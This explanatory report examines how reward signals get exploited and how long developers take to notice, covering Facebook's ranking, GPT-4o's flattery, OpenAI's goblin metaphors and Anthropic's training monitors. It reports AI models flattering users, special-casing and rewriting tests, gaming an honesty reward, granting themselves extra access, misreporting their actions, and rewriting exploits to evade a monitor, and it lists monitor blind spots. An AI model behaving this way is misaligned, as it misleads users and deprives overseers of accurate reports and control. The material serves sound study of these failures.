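When the ranking multiplies an accurate prediction by a badly chosen weight and sorts the feed by the result, the trained models and the sorting rule together promote posts that score well but that people don't want. This is reward exploitation as defined earlier, although the prediction models alone were not exploiting anything in a narrow sense. If a model gives a post an 8% chance of an angry reaction and 8% of similar users do react angrily, the prediction is correct.

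Publishers and politicians were gaming the same measure. The Polish party changed what it wrote, and the ranking then distributed those posts. Ordinary users gamed it too, for example by posting comments containing only a full stop, each of which counted as much as 15 likes until Facebook changed the rule in 2020.

The two effects are separable in principle. A new ranking is responsible if it shows people angrier posts from the same supply, while publishers are responsible if their posts become angrier under the same ranking. At Facebook, both probably happened and reinforced each other. The internal reports document the publishers' part best, because the parties described it themselves.

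Part of this story can fairly be described as Facebook choosing a bad goal, with nothing exploiting it. The company was worried about falling engagement, rewarded comments and reactions, and got more of them than it would have otherwise. The pressure to protect MSI supports this reading. But it doesn't explain the angry reaction well. Setting that reaction's weight to zero left activity unchanged, so the weight seems to have been a poor proxy even for someone who cared only about engagement.

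### Why ordinary A/B tests missed the harm

Companies like these test most changes with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare a chosen measure between the two groups. These tests are very good at showing how a change affects that measure over the next week or two, but they can miss slow harm for several reasons.

Short A/B tests can mislead developers because users take time to learn. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied this on Google's search pages in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. If Google shows more ads, it earns more at first. But the additional ads are worse on average, and people gradually learn to ignore ads, which the researchers call ads blindness. Developers who rely on an A/B test that ends before this happens will show more ads than is good for users or revenue.

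The remedy is to keep showing the two groups different numbers of ads for months. The difference between the groups at the end still mixes the immediate effect of seeing more ads with the effect of having learned to ignore them. To isolate the learning, the experimenters can then show both groups the same pages. If the group that used to see more ads now clicks less often, the difference must come from what its members have learned. According to Linden's *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about this research, Google cut mobile advertising by half as a result.

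YouTube found something similar when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Over two and a half months, watch time rose by 0.5% compared with leaving the videos alone. An effect that small and slow would be easy to miss in a test lasting only a few days.

A change that drives away the most annoyed users can also distort the results, because the average engagement of those who remain may stay level or even rise. The comparison then has to include everyone originally assigned to each group, even those who left.

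Publishers are a harder problem, because both groups of users see posts from the same publishers. Write $Y(r, s)$ for the quality of the feed under ranking $r$ when publishers supply the mix of posts $s$. The old ranking led to supply $s_0$ and the new one leads to $s_1$. Then the full effect of the change is

$$Y(r_1, s_1) - Y(r_0, s_0) = \underbrace{[Y(r_1, s_1) - Y(r_0, s_1)]}_{\text{visible in a comparison group}} + \underbrace{[Y(r_0, s_1) - Y(r_0, s_0)]}_{\text{invisible}}$$

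Suppose a new ranking lowers feed quality from 70 to 55 on some scale. Quality also falls to 60 for users who keep the old ranking, because the posts are now angrier. Comparing the two groups shows a loss of 5 points and misses the other 10. Running the test for longer doesn't help, and a test on a small share of users before launch would probably not have changed publishers' behaviour at all. A company could detect the missing loss by changing the ranking in some countries but not others, or by listening to publishers. Facebook learned about it from publishers and political parties.

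Finally, the chosen measure may be wrong, in which case a longer test only measures the wrong thing more precisely. A/B tests also favoured the flattering April 2025 version of GPT-4o.

### Contradictory metrics and outside audits

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a misleading result from an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing. A bug gave users very poor search results, yet queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the ads had become more useful relative to the results. Bing's executives had been using its share of all searches and its revenue per search as top-level goals, and many projects aimed to increase them.

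The team dealt with the contradiction by splitting the number of queries into parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't change much in an experiment, because the design fixes the size of each group. More sessions per user is a good sign, since satisfied people come back. More queries per session is usually a bad sign, although a fall can also mean that people gave up. Suppose users normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, and a bug changes this to 9.8 sessions with 2.3 queries each. The total rises from 20 queries to about 22.5, which looks like a 13% improvement even though people are coming back less and struggling more. Kohavi and colleagues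 recommended optimising sessions per user.

A developer can look for exploits the same way, by tracking several measures that should move together and investigating when they diverge. In summer 2018, Facebook's interaction figures looked good while its user surveys did not. The contradiction was a useful signal, but someone still had to decide which measure to believe, and Facebook had already chosen interaction as its target.

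Outsiders can run their own comparison if they can see what the ranking selects. Milli and colleagues did this on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of them. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order. Because both sets came from the same moment, the difference between them is mostly due to the ranking rather than to the publishers.

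The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side. Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. The company's main evidence was therefore favourable, but it didn't measure whether people liked the political tweets they were shown.

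The audit also tested a possible correction by reordering the roughly 20 tweets according to what each participant said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the participant's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A developer who replaced engagement with stated preferences might therefore fix one exploit and create a milder version of another.

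Data collection for the audit took just over two weeks, a short time compared with the years Facebook's weights stayed in place. Because the audit covers a single period, it can't establish when the ranking began to favour angry tweets. It also misses any effect the ranking had already had on what people wrote, since tweets from people who had learned to write more angrily would appear in both sets. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, so the sizes of the effects may differ for the whole site.

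## GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people excessively, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that sycophantic models may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable" without giving better answers, which makes sycophancy a form of reward exploitation. As at Facebook, people's reactions were part of the measure, but a language model can write whatever earns the reaction, while Facebook's ranking could only choose among posts that people had already written.

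### How the reward changed

OpenAI's reward combines several weighted signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can also reward agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

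OpenAI tests many small training adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. In April, the adjustments also included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. In an invented example, a user plans to quit a steady job and sell hand-painted doorstops. The chatbot could answer candidly that the user would have to sell forty a day to cover the rent, or it could flatter the user by calling the plan visionary. Of the three signals that rate these answers, the third rewards using what the chatbot remembers about the user, including that the user has long loved doorstops.

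| Signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary reward | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Thumbs | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Like Facebook's ranking score, the total reward is a weighted sum:

| Version | Weights (primary, thumbs, memory) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old reward | 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs added | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
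| Memory added | 0.7, 0, 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Both added | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

The candid answer wins whenever the developers test one change at a time. With both changes, the flattering answer wins, and training makes answers like it more likely. The primary signal still prefers candour as strongly as before, but it counts for less. (OpenAI did not publish its weights, and it did not say that the memory change altered the reward at all.)

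OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reached a similar but more definite conclusion, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined the ingredients of the update and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. All of these accounts ultimately come from OpenAI's own staff, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be.

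### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints began right away. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. VentureBeat reported that the critics included Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for 72 hours in 2023, and Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

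OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Changing the prompt is quick because it requires no retraining, but it leaves the trained tendency in place. On Monday 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

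OpenAI recognized the problem about three days after the rollout began and took roughly two more to fix it fully. Facebook needed years. One reason is probably that anyone could see the flattery in a single reply and post a screenshot. Users have much less reason to complain about a harmless verbal habit, such as the goblin metaphors that later spread through OpenAI's models. OpenAI also had an older version ready to restore.

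### The warning before release

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline tests, which score the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and other areas. The update's results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, which doesn't include a chatbot flattering ordinary people. OpenAI also had some tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

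None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although the company knew of the risk. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing it in GPT-4o for a while. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A test was feasible, because its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

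OpenAI also ran A/B tests with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. These tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they had much the same weakness as the new reward, though they could have caught many other faults. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, training on the clicks produces more flattery, and a test that counts the clicks shows an improvement.

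The remaining check was OpenAI's "vibe check", in which experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt. According to OpenAI, some of them said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The update had good test results, and the company launched it despite these subjective impressions. A week later, it wrote that this "was the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the same decision from inside OpenAI. Engineers had made many versions of the update, and one that staff called HH stood out in A/B testing. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate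 users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

The newspaper's reporting confirms OpenAI's main admission, but the two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Times' sources say a team had identified the problem and was discussing it by name. The accounts could both be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. The difference matters for judging the decision to release the model, because a fault that the company's own rules discourage is a much stronger reason to hold back a model users prefer than vague unease is.

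Both accounts place the first sign of the problem before release, but neither gives the day. The three days after release are therefore the time it took public complaints to make OpenAI act, which the testers' objections had not done, rather than the time it took anyone at OpenAI to see a sign of the problem. A sycophancy test might well have prevented the launch, because it would have given the testers a number to weigh against the A/B results.

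### Whether earlier versions also flattered users

HH was probably not the first flattering version. After the rollback, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these updates included GG, the late March version that OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

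An even earlier sign came in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this "got it on our radar" as a new kind of behaviour. The emails are weaker evidence of flattery than the testers' comments, since a person can feel understood without being flattered. GG appeared only in late March, so some of the emails may concern the version before it, which would put the onset even earlier.

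| Start of the count | Date | Delay until late April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rollout of HH | 24 April | About 3 days |
| Staff tests of HH | Before 24 April, exact date unknown | More than 3 days |
| Release of GG | Late March | About 4 to 5 weeks |
| Any flattering version before GG | Unknown | Longer than 5 weeks |

The first row is the easiest to defend for the extreme flattery that caused the outcry. The third row is better for flattery in general, though it relies on Altman's brief remark and the Times' reporting. OpenAI has not published comparable measurements of how sycophantic each version was, so it isn't clear whether GG had a mild form of the same exploit or nearly the full form.

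An earlier onset also complicates the explanation, because if OpenAI introduced the thumbs signal with HH, that signal can't have caused the flattery in GG. Perhaps other parts of the reward already favoured agreeable answers. The company may also have been using the clicks in some other way, since its first statement describes teaching models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as if this were routine.

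OpenAI was not well equipped to notice the milder flattery, because its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The Times did not establish how much any single version contributed, but HH was in general use for less than a week, and the newspaper describes ChatGPT validating some users' beliefs throughout the spring and summer. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. This remedy for the milder flattery came more than three months after Altman had publicly acknowledged the problem.

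### What OpenAI changed, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on qualitative signals even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it would revise how it used feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

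Most of these measures help catch a flattering model before release, but they do not remove the incentive to train one. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that fully addressing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how developers train models. Commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

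A later decision gives some evidence on whether OpenAI kept its promise to block launches. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Jain also faulted how it reported its work to users. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, including cases where it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

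In spring 2025, OpenAI's tests for deception had rarely been able to stop a launch, so this is a real change. The checks also seem to have moved earlier, since OpenAI's safety overview for the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, lists an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model.

However, the 2026 decision was easier than the 2025 one in one important respect, because the staff who wanted to stop the launch had test results to support them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. In 2025, the testers had only their impressions, which the numbers contradicted. The shelving shows that OpenAI will act on a bad result in a test it already has. It is still unclear whether it would now hold back a model that scored well on every test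 but felt wrong to its testers.

The reports also did not show that GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were reward exploitation. A model could learn to overstep its instructions if the reward counted only finished tasks, and to misreport its actions if the judge read only its final summary. Jain's remark that the model had become less lazy is consistent with this explanation, but also with others. The case can't be used to measure a detection delay because the behaviour has no known link to the reward and no known start date.

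## OpenAI's goblin metaphors, November 2025 to April 2026

About seven months after withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI found a much milder oddity in its models. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, they used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. Staff counted the mentions of goblins that month, but the company took about four more months to trace them to a reward meant to teach ChatGPT an optional "Nerdy" personality. By then, OpenAI was already training its next model.

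### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality

ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities. The system prompt for one of them, Nerdy, described a playful, wise mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The part of the prompt that OpenAI published doesn't mention creatures. But OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward for this style, and the reward tended to be higher for answers with creature metaphors. Nobody had intended this, so the goblin metaphors count as reward exploitation, though nearly harmless.

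OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. It explains the spread to other answers as a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain "goblin", so training makes the word more likely along with the rest of the style.
3. The word appears in more rollouts.
4. OpenAI reuses some of these rollouts as examples for a model to imitate, a step called supervised fine-tuning.
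5. The model that imitates them uses the word even more readily, including in its own rollouts.

The fourth step can spread the habit beyond the Nerdy personality. The reward depends on the prompt, but a model that imitates the finished answers may learn to mention goblins regardless of the prompt. A new model can also pick up the habit by imitating answers that an older model wrote.

OpenAI has not said how much of the spread came from reused rollouts. It tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To illustrate with invented numbers, if mentions rose from 1 in 100 answers to 1 in 10 with the prompt, they might have risen from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500 without it.

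The figures from ChatGPT itself are much less even. A chart that OpenAI published compares the frequency of "goblin" in GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2:

| Personality | Change | New rate as a multiple of the old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 40 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

OpenAI doesn't explain why the chart and the training figures differ. They may cover different stages of training, and each personality's prompt could encourage or suppress goblin metaphors. Whatever the explanation, someone using the default personality would have seen only a modest rise.

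An experiment prompted by this case suggests that a habit trained under one system prompt doesn't always spread to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt and then tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. One model mentioned goblins in 60% of answers under that prompt and in 51% under the others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than under the others.

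The team then taught models the habit in two rounds, first with no system prompt and then under one of three system prompts. These models mentioned goblins in 73% of answers under the prompt used in the second round and 68% under the other prompts, compared with 64% and 0.4% for models that skipped the first round. The Nerdy reward may therefore have had such wide effects because OpenAI's models had already learned to mention goblins in ordinary conversation, which could have come from reused rollouts or an older tendency to use the word. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because its models were far smaller than OpenAI's and learned the habit by imitation instead of from a reward.

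### From the first count to the cause

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT after GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so "goblin" may still have been rare after almost tripling. The company decided that the increase did not look especially alarming.

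This was a reasonable judgement about harm. But the count also showed that something had changed the model's vocabulary, and OpenAI doesn't report looking for the cause at that point. Comparing the personalities would have been a natural next step, and the later investigation began with that comparison.

The next model to show a big rise was GPT-5.4, whose safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), is dated 5 March. That month, a user called pants2 posted *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* on the forum Hacker News, reporting that the word came up in almost every conversation, and three times in four messages of a recent one. One reply suggested that "gremlin" and similar words might be useful in explanations because they convey a lot of meaning concisely. Another suggested that OpenAI might have planted the words as a watermark.

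OpenAI's staff had noticed the rise too, and this time they compared ChatGPT's personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the average:

$$\text{Nerdy: } \frac{66.7}{2.5} \approx 26.7 \qquad \text{all others: } \frac{33.3}{97.5} \approx 0.34 \qquad \text{ratio: } \frac{26.7}{0.34} \approx 78$$

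Nerdy answers therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other answers. OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread the word more evenly. The same objection applies to the idea that goblins are just efficient metaphors.

The ratio still doesn't show that the reward was the cause. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI's next test addressed both possibilities by comparing answers to the same task. With help from Codex, its coding agent, the company compared the scores that each reward signal had given to reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores for outputs containing neither word.

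Suppose the model writes eight answers explaining why a bridge sways in the wind. Three mention goblins and get an average Nerdy reward of 0.74, while the other five average 0.66. The 0.08 difference can't come from the topic or the prompt, because all eight answers share them. On a single task, the three answers may simply have been better. If answers that mention goblins keep scoring higher across many tasks, chance becomes a poor explanation.

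The Nerdy reward stood out immediately, favouring answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The company did not publish the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields this percentage is 21 (16 of 21). If the reward had no preference and the datasets were independent, it would favour creature words in at least 16 of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time.

The test doesn't show that the word "goblin" itself raised the score. Answers with goblins are probably more playful throughout, and that may have raised the score instead. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the answers again, but it has not reported doing so. Whatever raised the score, training reinforced answers that contained goblins, so the word spread.

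OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins became much rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. The account published on 29 April doesn't date the reward comparison, so the best available date for recognition is mid-March, when OpenAI took the first known corrective step. The delay was between three and a half and four and a half months, depending on the starting day in November, and nearly all of it came after the first signal.

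### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the goblin metaphors. Many of the examples GPT-5.5 had imitated contained "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after Nerdy was retired.

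OpenAI employees noticed the goblin metaphors as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The habit may have gone beyond metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki asked the model to draw a unicorn out of text characters and got something closer to a goblin.

OpenAI could no longer keep the examples out of training, so it added an instruction to Codex's prompt, the same kind of quick patch it had used on GPT-4o. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quoted the instruction on 28 April, a day before OpenAI explained it. The instruction was never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were unambiguously relevant to the user's query. OpenAI's explanation included a command for removing the instruction.

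Riedl, a researcher whom Northeastern University (2026) interviewed, said that companies commit a whole data centre to training for months and have little influence once it starts. He said that if an unwanted behaviour gets into the training, they won't find out until months later. This only partly fits GPT-5.5, because OpenAI stored rollouts during training and could search them at any time once it knew which word to look for. A habit found late was a harder problem, because it had already entered the next model's training examples. The four months of goblin metaphors did little harm in themselves, but in that time OpenAI began another training run with the cause still in place.

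### Whether the goblins are older than GPT-5.1

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, but says the habit may have started earlier and links to a Reddit thread about how ChatGPT refers to people. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a post on a language blog, gives more precise dates from the writer's chat history. "Gremlin" first appears there on 23 November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and becomes frequent in March and April 2025. "Goblin" first appears on 27 March 2025, probably also from GPT-4o.

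The blogger suggests that the words came from Tumblr and Reddit, where people jokingly call themselves goblins and gremlins. OpenAI reportedly made deals in 2024 to train on text from both sites. The blogger had seen the words only in casual chats, never in Codex, and had assumed that OpenAI added them on purpose to make ChatGPT sound young.

A model can pick up the word "goblin" from ordinary text without being rewarded for it, so an early use of the word is not necessarily evidence of the exploit. OpenAI has not published the two things needed to date the exploit: a reward comparison on older models and the date it first used the Nerdy reward. Even the 175% rise after GPT-5.1 has not been directly linked to that reward, because the evidence implicating the reward comes from the analysis after GPT-5.4. The delay was about four months if the exploit began with GPT-5.1, and almost a year if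 the use of "goblin" on 27 March 2025 was already part of it.

### Why no test or training graph moved

Release tests mostly check whether an answer is correct and safe, and an answer can be both while containing goblin metaphors. The training graphs didn't help either, because rewarded goblin metaphors would only have raised the score slightly. Nerdy answers were also too rare to noticeably change an average, at about 25 of every 1,000 ChatGPT responses.

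Reading individual answers didn't help much either. Unlike GPT-4o's flattery, a single "little goblin" can seem charming, as OpenAI says. The habit looked suspicious only when someone counted the goblins across many answers, and nobody had reason to do that until a researcher happened to come across a few.

A developer could instead compare each new model's vocabulary with its predecessor's and investigate the words whose use has risen most. This would probably have caught the goblins in November without anyone having to suspect them first. It would also raise false alarms, as with the frogs, because users' topics change too. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a broader method that compares two models' outputs and lists the differences in plain language. In one comparison, the differences included more blanks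 left for the user to fill in, more self-contradiction and fewer references to sources. Nobody has to name the side effect in advance, but the sampled outputs could still miss a habit that is rare outside one personality.

*The goblins are the paperclips*, a May 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues that people noticed this exploit only because it involved a single noun that anyone can search for. Most rewarded habits would be less obvious, such as a change in how often a model uses its tools or how confident it sounds. The essay concludes that rewards probably affect unrelated behaviour far more often than the known cases suggest. It gives no count to support this, but OpenAI's search supports it slightly, since the company found the raccoons and pigeons only after it went looking for goblins.

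Developers might also limit such habits without noticing them. In their goblin experiments, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty whenever training changed how the model answered with no system prompt. This reduced the share of answers mentioning goblins under other prompts from 51% to 6%, while the model kept the habit where the team had taught it. In a separate coding exercise, a model could earn full marks by writing its own empty test. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it cheated in 42 to 55% of answers, depending on the prompt. With a similar penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% and kept most of its gains in accuracy.

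## Anthropic's coding and agent training, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI found the goblins largely by chance, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been building monitors since early 2025 that scan training rollouts for unwanted behaviour in general. Anthropic found an exploit in its first model of 2025 only late in training, but in February 2026 it caught two within about three days. Over the same period, however, it was adding training environments faster than its staff could check them, and reviewers dismissed some correct warnings.

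### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the special-cased tests

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes special-cased tests when it worked as a coding agent, much like the invented postage model. It also sometimes rewrote tests to match its code's output. Both behaviors mostly occurred after several attempts to solve the problem properly had failed, for instance because the tests contradicted each other. Anthropic traced the behavior to reward exploitation during reinforcement learning.

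User testing missed the special-casing because it was rare in normal use and needed a long coding session to appear. Anthropic caught it by monitoring training rollouts. Monitoring the model's chain of thought had helped to uncover the behaviour, but the same kind of monitoring found no special-casing on 9,833 varied prompts, so a developer who checked only ordinary prompts would have missed it.

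In rollouts where the exploit occurred, it was fairly easy to spot because the model often labelled it with a code comment such as "special case for test XYZ". In a separate experiment, Anthropic added clues to multiple-choice questions, including a snippet of grading code that named one option as correct. When the model switched to that option, its chain of thought almost never mentioned the code. A monitor that relied on the chain of thought would have missed nearly all of these cases.

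The system card presents the detection as a success and gives no date for it. Anthropic's later *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company did not detect the tendency until late in training. The delay must have been shorter than the reinforcement learning run, but Anthropic has not published the length of the run or the point at which the tendency began. The late discovery also left little time for a fix. Anthropic only partly mitigated the problem before launch, and it advised customers to watch for repeated edits and test runs on a single file, comments that hinted at special handling, and unexpected changes to test files.

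Anthropic (2025) tested the next generation, Claude 4, for reward exploitation and published the results in a system card in May. The results for one test, Impossible Tasks, were wrong, and Anthropic published the correct ones in August, more than two months later.

### Three days of Mythos Preview's training

In February 2026, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it later gave to only a small group of customers. Staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The habit had spread from training environments that did mention one. Anthropic doesn't say whether the notes raised the model's score. They plausibly could where another model judges the work, because a comment such as "all edge cases handled" might sway it.

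The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. If a judge gives credit for admitting uncertainty, a model can earn that credit by adding "I have not verified this" to every claim, including the ones it has verified. The reader then can't tell which claims are doubtful, although the reward was meant to make that clear.

Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved three days earlier, changed the environments, and resumed training, losing three days of computing. This remedy was cleaner than any OpenAI had for the goblins in GPT-5.5, because the saved copy had not yet learned the behaviour and Anthropic didn't have to train it away.

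The rollback also gives one of the tightest upper limits on how long a large developer took to notice an exploit. If the saved copy was free of both exploits, they took hold during the next three days of training, and Anthropic recognised them within that time. The delay in calendar time could be a little longer if the run was paused while staff investigated. The limit also depends on how thoroughly Anthropic checked the saved copy, since an exploit that appears in one rollout in ten thousand is easy to miss.

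Other problems in the same model took longer to understand. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) says that early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes gave themselves more access than they should have, or caused damage while working around an obstacle. The most worrying cases arose when Anthropic's staff used the model for complex work, and the company's tests had not produced them. Training monitors had earlier shown loosely similar exploitation, but "it was not clear how these would generalize to real use". Anthropic therefore had something like a first signal during training but recognised the severity only after deploying the model internally.

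In response, the company added environments that tempt the model into such actions and penalise it for taking them. These environments give no reward for finishing the task, because the model might otherwise have learned to finish it by the same means but less visibly.

A related tendency has persisted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded. The effects on its behaviour seemed modest, but Anthropic considers the trend worth watching.

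### How much the monitor caught

Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on a set of realistic exploits. For about 90% of them, the monitor raised enough flags that Anthropic would have rated the exploit a severe issue if it had appeared in training. It did not reliably catch the following:

- The model completed only the part of a task that would be graded, or sought out tasks that offered easy points.
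- It stated a wrong answer so confidently that the judge accepted it.
- It tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor put down to inefficiency.
- It used an exploit that the prompt had declared acceptable. (Developers sometimes give this permission on purpose, so that a model which learns the exploit doesn't also learn that breaking rules pays.)

The first two are probably the most troublesome in practice, because the output looks like ordinary work.

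Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite rollouts that the monitor had reliably caught, to make the exploits harder to detect. After one attempt, detection rates fell by 1 to 60%, but every exploit would still have counted as severe. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the exploits below the threshold for severe. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor, so they get no practice at evading it.

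The 90% figure applies to exploits that staff already knew well enough to put in a test. The rate for new kinds of exploits is unknown but probably lower.

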